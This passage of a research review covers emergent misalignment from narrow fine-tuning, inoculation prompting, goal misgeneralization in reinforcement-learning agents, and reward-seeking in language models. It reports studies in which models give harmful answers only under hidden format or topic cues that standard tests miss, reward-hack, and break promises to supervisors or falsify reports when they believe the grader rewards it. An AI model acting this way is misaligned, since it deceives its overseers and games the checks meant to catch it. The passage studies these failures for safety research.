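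If the two sizes were swapped, the output on other requests would rise by only 0.1. The account therefore depends on which features pretraining has made strong. *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods* (2026) tested this with small models trained on artificial tasks, where each task had a normal and a "misaligned" version. A narrow change spread further in models that had seen more of the misaligned versions in pretraining. For a hard task, the ratio of the change in other domains to the change on the task itself rose from about 0.20 to 0.37.

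Zhang and colleagues looked for a narrow solution by fine-tuning one model on risky financial advice with several learning-rate schedules. No schedule gave clearly better behaviour on other questions at the same or lower training loss. This is only weak evidence that narrow solutions are hard to find, because changing the schedule explores only a few of the solutions that fit the training data.

### What happens when ordinary answers are added

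In the linear model, a single ordinary answer to a request without code would change the learned weights to (0, 1), the only weights that fit when the output on (3, 0) must stay at zero. The harmful answers would then depend entirely on the code feature, and anything that activates this feature would produce them.

Dubiński and colleagues found much the same in real models when they mixed insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations. Even with 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to fewer than 0.4% of the standard questions. When they told the model to fill in a template and return its answer as a Python string, 25.0% of its answers to the same questions were misaligned. With only 20% insecure code, 22.3% of the answers in this format were still misaligned.

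The cue can also be a topic rather than a format. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes with a poisonous ingredient, and the rest were harmless recipes without fish. After this training, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to someone bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to someone bored on a fishing trip were misaligned. It had learned to sometimes give misaligned answers when a prompt involved the sea, so tests without that cue would miss this behavior. This generalization is broader than poisoning fish dishes but narrower than being harmful in all contexts.

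### A persona or a matter of distance

Another explanation is that fine-tuning strengthens a malicious *persona*, a character the model learned to imitate in pretraining. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, argue against a general switch of this kind. Before fine-tuning, they measured how close the model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts was to that of the average training prompt. After fine-tuning, the model gave more harmful answers to the closer prompts. The rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. We would expect this if fine-tuning changes how the model uses features that the test prompts share with the training prompts to different degrees.

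The correlation is somewhat inflated because it was calculated from averages over groups of up to 20 prompts, using the layer that worked best. In three of the four datasets, open-ended prompts also lay closer to the training data, so the correlation may arise because such prompts leave more room for harm. This does not explain the result for the fourth dataset, insecure code, where openness was not linked to distance.

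The format of the training data mattered as much as its content. When Li and colleagues rewrote the same material in a different format, for example by presenting bad medical advice as code, the rate of misaligned answers fell by 52.5% on average. Different datasets also changed models in different ways. In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing the internal direction most associated with misalignment cut the rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%. Removing the corresponding direction from a model trained on insecure code raised that model's rate to 15.3%.

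They also prompted models to act evil, and found that harmfulness had almost no correlation with distance on average (−0.08). This is weaker evidence against personas, because the individual correlations ranged from −0.66 to 0.69, and a persona that a prompt evokes may not spread in the same way as one that fine-tuning strengthens. Their results still rule out a single mechanism that affects all prompts equally.

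### Safe answers that were also longer

Several researchers had reported that a few good examples quickly reverse emergent misalignment. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned one model on risky financial advice, then on safe advice for the same questions, then on risky advice again. At first, 40 safe examples sharply reduced the rate of misaligned answers, and the later risky advice barely raised it again. The safe advice seemed to have both reversed the misalignment and protected the model against its return.

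However, the safe answers were also much longer than the risky ones. After Rao and colleagues matched the lengths, most of the rapid recovery disappeared, and the risky advice could misalign the model again. The researchers had attributed the recovery to safety, but it depended largely on length. They did not establish how length produced it. Longer answers may give the model more words to learn from, or they may change its style enough to affect the test.

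Rao and colleagues conclude that the evidence for emergent misalignment is less robust than earlier work suggested. Their experiment is strong evidence against quick realignment, at least for this model and dataset, but weaker evidence against the original effect, which they reproduced.

### What one score leaves out

Most studies measure emergent misalignment by the share of bad answers to eight standard questions. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets and measured eight behaviours separately, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions from the same domain as the training data. If a behaviour's rate goes from r to r′, its shift is

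(r′ − r) / (1 − r),

so a rise from 20% to 40% counts as 0.25, and 1 is the worst possible.

The usual score correlated strongly with the average shift (0.84) but was a poor guide to which behaviours had shifted. Two fine-tuned models with identical scores typically differed by 0.28 on the behaviour where they were furthest apart, which is four times the measurement noise. Fine-tuning on insecure code gave an average score of 0.00 on the standard questions across the eight models, yet it shifted discrimination by 0.18. Researchers who relied on the standard questions would have concluded that the models had learned only the narrow rule.

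The average shift ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B, with no clear relation to model size. Both extremes are hard to interpret. Ministral also lost 6.7 points on tests of ability, so some of its bad answers may be mistakes. Qwen's shift may be small because the fine-tuning method was applied to only part of its unusual architecture.

Matched datasets with the same questions but good answers produced almost no shift, which counts against the idea that any fine-tuning weakens a model's earlier safety training. But when Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on answers to chemistry questions from an online forum, even the most upvoted answers caused some broad misalignment, though less than the most downvoted ones.

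### Naming the trait in the prompt

If a model adopts a broad trait because that is the easiest way to fit the training examples, one remedy is to give it an easier way to fit them. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) add an instruction to show the unwanted trait to the training examples, then leave the instruction out when they use the model.

In one simple experiment, researchers fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on maths answers written in Spanish and in capital letters. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model also answered unrelated prompts in Spanish and in capitals. When every training example began with "You always speak in Spanish", the model later answered in English, but still often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, it answered in Spanish with almost no capitals. The training answers were identical in all three cases, so the instruction alone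 determined which habit carried over.

The loss function may explain this. If the instruction raises the probability that the model gives a Spanish opening word from 1% to 95%, the gradient towards that word falls to about a twentieth of what it was, leaving little to learn about responding in Spanish. Capitals remain unlikely, so the gradient towards them stays large. The method deliberately uses gradient starvation, with the instruction as the strong cue.

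Two experiments support this explanation. In training on insecure code, the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced emergent misalignment, though the model still learned to write insecure code. An instruction of similar form that mentioned no flaw in the code had no such effect. In the other experiment, Tan and colleagues taught a small model that "Bob" speaks Spanish, and then "You are Bob" worked about as well as an explicit instruction to speak Spanish. The same method worked less well with "Alice" and capitals. An instruction can thus only explain away a trait that earlier training has connected with it.

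Engineers also have to know which trait to name in the instruction. *Distillation for Incrimination and Distillation for Capabilities* (2026) tried to stop a model from picking up another model's preference for an animal, and this worked only when the instruction described the preference specifically enough. Some instructions fail because they don't bring out the trait they name. In *Inoculation Adapters* (2026), models often did not behave badly when told to, possibly because they refused. Asking them to play a "villainous and wicked advisor" drew out more of the bad behavior.

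### The instruction as a new cue

The model can still learn to show the unwanted trait when the instruction is present. Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on harmless personal answers that matched Hitler's biography, mixed with ordinary examples. When asked its name in the format of those answers, the model said "Hitler" 31% of the time. They then repeated the training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of the ten resulting models gave that name at most 1% of the time without the instruction, but close to 100% of the time with it. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", often led models to give the name.

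The wording of the instruction had itself become a cue. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) found the same with an invented word that marked bad behaviour in training. The model often still showed the behaviour when the instruction containing the word was negated. An instruction's meaning matters during training because it determines how much of the behaviour the instruction explains, but afterwards a model may respond to little more than familiar words.

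The effect is weaker when the training answers are more likely under the model. In one experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give false answers to trivia questions when an instruction asked for them. When the test included that instruction, 11.6% of the model's answers to the standard questions were misaligned if GPT-4.1 itself had written the false training answers, and 21.6% if another model had. Training on a model's own answers did not reduce misalignment for every model they tried.

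*Don't Inoculate Everything* (2026) notes, in reviewing earlier work, that wanted traits can also become conditional on an instruction. An instruction that appears in every training example correlates with the good habits as reliably as with the bad ones, and it is absent when people use the model.

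## Which goals agents pick up from their rewards

In *reinforcement learning*, a network learns from scores for its actions rather than from example texts, as in fine-tuning a language model. The network controls an *agent*, such as a character in a video game, which observes its situation and acts. Engineers attach a number, called a *reward*, to certain outcomes, which the agent receives when they occur. Training changes the network's weights so that actions that led to more reward become more likely.

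Several goals can fit the same rewards, just as several rules can fit the same labels. Suppose a game rewards an agent for touching a coin that is at the right-hand end of every training level. "Go to the coin" and "go right" then earn the same reward throughout training, so the rewards cannot determine which goal the agent learns.

### A coin at the end of the level

*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) introduced CoinRun, a game for testing how well agents cope with new levels. The character starts at the far left and has to avoid obstacles to reach a coin at the far right. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained agents on such levels and then moved the coin to random places. The agents still avoided the obstacles and ran to the end of the level, but they generally ignored the coin.

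Langosco and colleagues use the term *goal misgeneralization* for cases where an agent gets little reward in a new setting because it still acts capably but appears to pursue something other than the intended goal. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has instead lost its capabilities. To separate the two cases formally, they compare how probable the agent's path would be if it were pursuing some goal with how probable it would be if it were not. In a small grid world where the goal had moved, a path to its old position was millions of times more probable if the agent was pursuing a goal. The calculation quickly becomes impractical as tasks get larger.

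Success rates alone can hide the problem. When *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment, the trained agent got the moved coin in 59.13% of levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent, which got it in 55.50%. The trained agent did not seek out the coin, and mostly picked it up when it happened to lie in the agent's way.

In the training levels, the coin also lay beside a wall, so "go to the wall" is another proxy that fits, besides "go right". Langosco and colleagues' agents had two parts, an *actor* that chooses actions and a *critic* that estimates future reward. The critic's estimates were high at the end of the level whether or not a coin was visible. When the researchers let the character pass through the end wall, the estimate peaked just before the wall, but the actor kept going right in all 114 episodes that got that far. The actor and critic had therefore learned different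 proxies from the same rewards.

### How many exceptions it takes

Placing the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels greatly reduced the problem, and doing so in more levels helped further. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) found that agents trained with coins scattered over only the rightmost fifth of each level generalized to coins anywhere.

This is a surprisingly small number of exceptions. If an agent that ignores the coin still runs into it about half of the time, it misses the reward in only about 1% of levels when 2% have randomly placed coins. In Waterbirds, the bird and background were mismatched in 5% of the photographs, and the network still relied heavily on the background. One likely reason for the difference is that a network can memorize those 240 photographs, whereas CoinRun generates its levels automatically and in great variety.

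Other tasks needed more varied training. Langosco and colleagues also trained agents to find a piece of cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. They gradually widened the region where the cheese could appear, but the agents kept using location as a proxy for the cheese until the region was quite large.

Agents can also learn to pursue a proxy because they encounter it more often than the intended goal. In another maze, agents were rewarded for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agents went out of their way to collect all the keys, though they needed only half of them to open every chest. Langosco and colleagues suggest that pursuing keys was easier to learn because the agents found keys more often than they earned rewards.

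### Maze agents with one or two past goals

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, studied proxies more systematically. They trained convolutional networks to walk through small mazes to an object with a fixed colour (black, red or blue) and shape (cross, plus, diamond or ring). Reaching the object gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave a penalty of 0.1. They trained twelve agents on one goal each, then trained 96 copies of these agents further with a red or black goal.

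The researchers then put two objects in each maze and recorded which one the agent reached first, across 100 episodes. They included a colour and two shapes that had not appeared in any goal, for a total of 24 objects and 276 pairs.

Training does not determine what an agent should do when there are two objects, so the choices could have been erratic. To test this, Brown and Young gave each object a score for each agent and assumed that the difference between two scores determines the probability of each choice, using the same formula that reward models use for pairs of answers. They fitted the scores to three quarters of an agent's choices. In the remaining quarter, excluding near-ties, the scores correctly predicted which object the agent would choose more often in 89.7% of pairs. The agents therefore had fairly consistent preferences among objects they had never had to choose between during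 training.

On average, these preferences followed shape more than colour, and the cross had the strongest influence. They also depended on the agent's whole history. Agents with two past goals still valued the features of the first, even when the second had neither. When the goals shared a feature, its value rose further, and the new feature gained much less value than it would have otherwise. This resembles gradient starvation, because when one feature already leads the agent to the reward, the agent has little to learn from the new one.

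### Predicting preferences from training history

Brown and Young also built a model that predicts an agent's preferences without observing its choices. Each feature has a value, and an object's value is the sum of the values of its colour and shape. Training on a goal raises that goal's total value to a fixed target, T. If u lists the current values of all features and g marks the two features of the goal, the values after training are approximately

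new u = u + (T − g·u) × Mg / (g·Mg).

The term T − g·u is the amount still missing, and the matrix M divides it among the features. M's diagonal entries measure how strongly each feature responds to training. For features that served as goals, the fitted diagonal entries are 8.9 for the cross, 6.1 for the ring and the plus, 4.8 for blue, 4.5 for red, 3.5 for the diamond and 1.6 for black. The off-diagonal entries describe how training on one feature changes the value of another.

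The table applies this formula with the fitted matrix and target (about 1.43), starting from values of zero for simplicity.

| Training | Value of red | Value of cross | Value of diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross | 0.47 | 0.97 | −0.05 |
| Red diamond | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.63 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.07 | 0.36 | 0.60 |

After training on the red diamond, a red cross already has a value of 0.60, so the second stage has to add only 0.83 instead of 1.43. Part of that increase goes to red, and the cross shape ends with little more than a third of the value it would have had without the first stage. The diamond shape keeps nearly all its value because the second stage gives the agent no reason to avoid diamonds. The model would then choose a blue diamond over a blue cross about 56% of the time, although all the recent reward came from crosses. After training on the red cross alone,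 it would do so 27% of the time. The real agents showed the same pattern when both goals were red.

The model used the same 57 fitted numbers for all 298 agents, including some that had trained with a second, worthless object in the maze. It predicted the preferred object correctly in 87.7% of pairs, or 79.0% when Brown and Young left out the episodes in which the agent reached neither object. On this second measure, a version that used only the latest goal scored 71.7%, and one that used both goals but ignored their order scored 78.6%. Past goals therefore matter, but their order adds little to the predictions overall. The study used one network design, one training algorithm and one random seed for each training history, so it is unclear how well the fitted numbers would apply to other agents.

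### Shape does not always beat colour

Brown and Young link the preference for shape to the inductive bias of convolutional networks. But Scimeca and colleagues' image classifiers, one of which was convolutional, relied on colour before shape. The difference between classifiers and agents doesn't fully explain these results either, because agents can also favour colour. Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line, then gave it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials.

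Even in Brown and Young's mazes, the result depended on the particular shape. The agent trained on a red cross went mainly for crosses, while the one trained on a red diamond went mainly for red objects. In the fitted strengths, the diamond likewise ranks below both red and blue. Black was the weakest goal feature, probably because the maze walls were also black, so the color did little to distinguish the goal.

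"Shape" and "colour" are therefore too broad for one ranking to hold across all tasks. How easily a network can use a cue depends on how the cue looks, what else is in the picture and what the network has already learned. This is compatible with the premise that networks favour easy cues, but researchers have to measure ease separately for each task, because a ranking found in one set of images is weak evidence about the ranking in another.

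### When the grader's approval is the cue

Engineers also use reinforcement learning to train language models. The model writes a program or an answer, and a *grader*, such as a set of automatic tests or a reward model, scores it. A good grader's scores usually match what the user wanted, so "do what the user wants" and "do what the grader rewards" usually lead to the same output, just as "go to the coin" and "go right" did.

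*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) calls a model *reward-seeking* to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. This differs from *reward hacking*, which is getting high reward through actions the designers did not intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives an example of each without the other. A well-known game-playing agent that drove a boat in circles was hacking its reward but had no concept of reward. A model that decides not to cheat on a test because a grader would probably notice is seeking reward without hacking it.

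A model can earn high reward without aiming at it. Suppose a habit appears in 2% of a model's attempts, and those attempts earn an average reward of 0.9 while the others earn 0.6. If each round of training makes attempts more common in proportion to their reward, the odds of the habit grow by half each round, and after ten rounds it appears in 54% of attempts. The same arithmetic applies to any habit that goes with higher reward, even one as simple as writing longer answers, and the model needs no representation of the reward.

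Betley (2026), in *Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns*, quotes an account of training in which computations inside a network gain or lose influence by selection. For example, rewards for tidying up could strengthen a computation that makes a robot grab whatever looks like trash in the centre of its view, even if the robot never represents those rewards. *Physics of RL* points out that, at the extreme, a model could memorize a good action for every training situation. To find out whether a model seeks reward, researchers have to change what it believes about the reward and see whether its behaviour changes.

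### Changing what a model believes about its grader

Højmark and colleagues did this by fine-tuning two copies of the same model on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one set, the grader favours double quotation marks in code and the company's leadership favours single ones. The other set reverses the two. If R is the share of programs with mostly double quotes, the measure is

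gap = logit R(grader favours double) − logit R(grader favours single),

where logit R = ln(R/(1 − R)). A positive gap means that the model sides with the grader. The researchers used documents because a model might treat a preference stated in the prompt as a test. They gave the two authorities opposite preferences because a model that learned only about the grader might infer that users wanted the same thing.

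To check the method, Højmark and colleagues trained versions of an open model, gpt-oss-120b, each to please a grader, users or the leadership. In nearly all cases, the gaps pointed to the authority that the version was trained to please. The exception was the version trained to please users, which seemed to lean slightly towards the grader on three of four tests. They attribute this to weak training and to the original model's leaning towards the grader.

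They then tested four checkpoints, copies saved during a training run for OpenAI's o3 model that included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the gap in the grader's favour grew during the run, whether the opposing authority was users, the leadership or a fictional EU law. The gaps between these other authorities changed much less, though they should have grown too if later checkpoints had only become better at learning from documents. The increase in the grader's favour was clear on two of the four main tests but smaller and less certain on the other two.

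In another experiment, the documents put honesty in conflict with finishing the task. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a particular editing tool, but then needed that tool to finish its work. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Documents: grader rewards finishing, leadership wants honesty | Documents: grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
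|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

In log-odds, the gap rose from about 0.75 to 4.2. The 87% is close to the late checkpoint's rate before it had learned from any documents, so most of the change came from the belief that the grader rewards honesty. The late checkpoint could behave honestly, but whether it did depended strongly on its beliefs about the grader. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, showed the same pattern.

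Training a model to cheat on tests also made it more sensitive to the grader. This resembles emergent misalignment, in which narrow training has broad effects. In a coding-style test, training to reward-hack raised the average gap in the grader's favour from 33 to 86 percentage points for gpt-oss-120b, but only from 2 to 15 points for Kimi K2.5, another open model.

Reinforcement learning does not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the o3 result with Olmo 3, an open model with published checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning, but did not find the effect. This does not refute the o3 result, since the two models were trained differently, but it is a reason not to generalize from one training run.

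### Why more varied training may not help

Moving the coin in CoinRun fixed the problem by breaking the link between the proxy and the reward. Engineers cannot break the link between the grader's approval and the reward in the same way, because the grader's approval determines the reward. Suppose the grader rewards the intended solution in 950 of 1,000 tasks and a wrong one in the other 50. A model that always does what people intended gets 950 rewards, while one that correctly predicts the grader gets all 1,000. Fixing the grader's mistakes would at best make the two totals equal. As Højmark and colleagues point out, training cannot penalize a reward-seeking model that predicts the grader correctly, however varied the tasks are.

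More variety in the tasks might even favour such a model. Suppose it makes 100,000 training attempts, reasoning about the grader in 2% of them and using task-specific skills in the rest. With 10 tasks, each specific skill gets 9,800 attempts of practice and reasoning about the grader gets 2,000. With 100 tasks, each specific skill gets only 980, but reasoning about the grader still gets 2,000 if practice on one task helps on all the others. Reasoning about the grader would get as much practice as each specific skill at about 50 tasks, or at about 500 if the model had started with 0.2% instead of 2%.

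*Physics of RL* develops this idea in a toy model, in which reward-seeking and task-specific skills improve with use and transfer partly between environments. In simulations, reward-seeking took over once there were enough environments, and the rarer it was at the start, the more environments this took. For this to happen, reward-seeking has to work better than task-specific skills on average at the start and transfer at least as well. The model also assumes that improving at a task through one approach does not help with the other, which *Physics of RL* calls probably unrealistic. If reward-seeking attempts could draw on task-specific skills, reward-seeking would take over more easily.

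The starting share matters because the model gets little practice at a strategy it rarely uses. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* describes such effects as "rich-get-richer" dynamics. These dynamics would make earlier training important for language models too, as it was for Brown and Young's agents.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. Arguments about such pressures have mostly been qualitative, and the framework is meant to let researchers test them quantitatively. The team checked the framework in experiments with several reinforcement-learning setups.

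The o3 measurements compare stages of a single run, so they do not test whether training on more varied tasks favours reward-seeking. *Physics of RL* proposes a more direct experiment. Researchers would first fine-tune a language model to reason about reward some of the time, then train copies of it on different numbers of environments. If the toy model is right, copies trained on more environments should need less of the initial fine-tuning for reward-seeking to take over.
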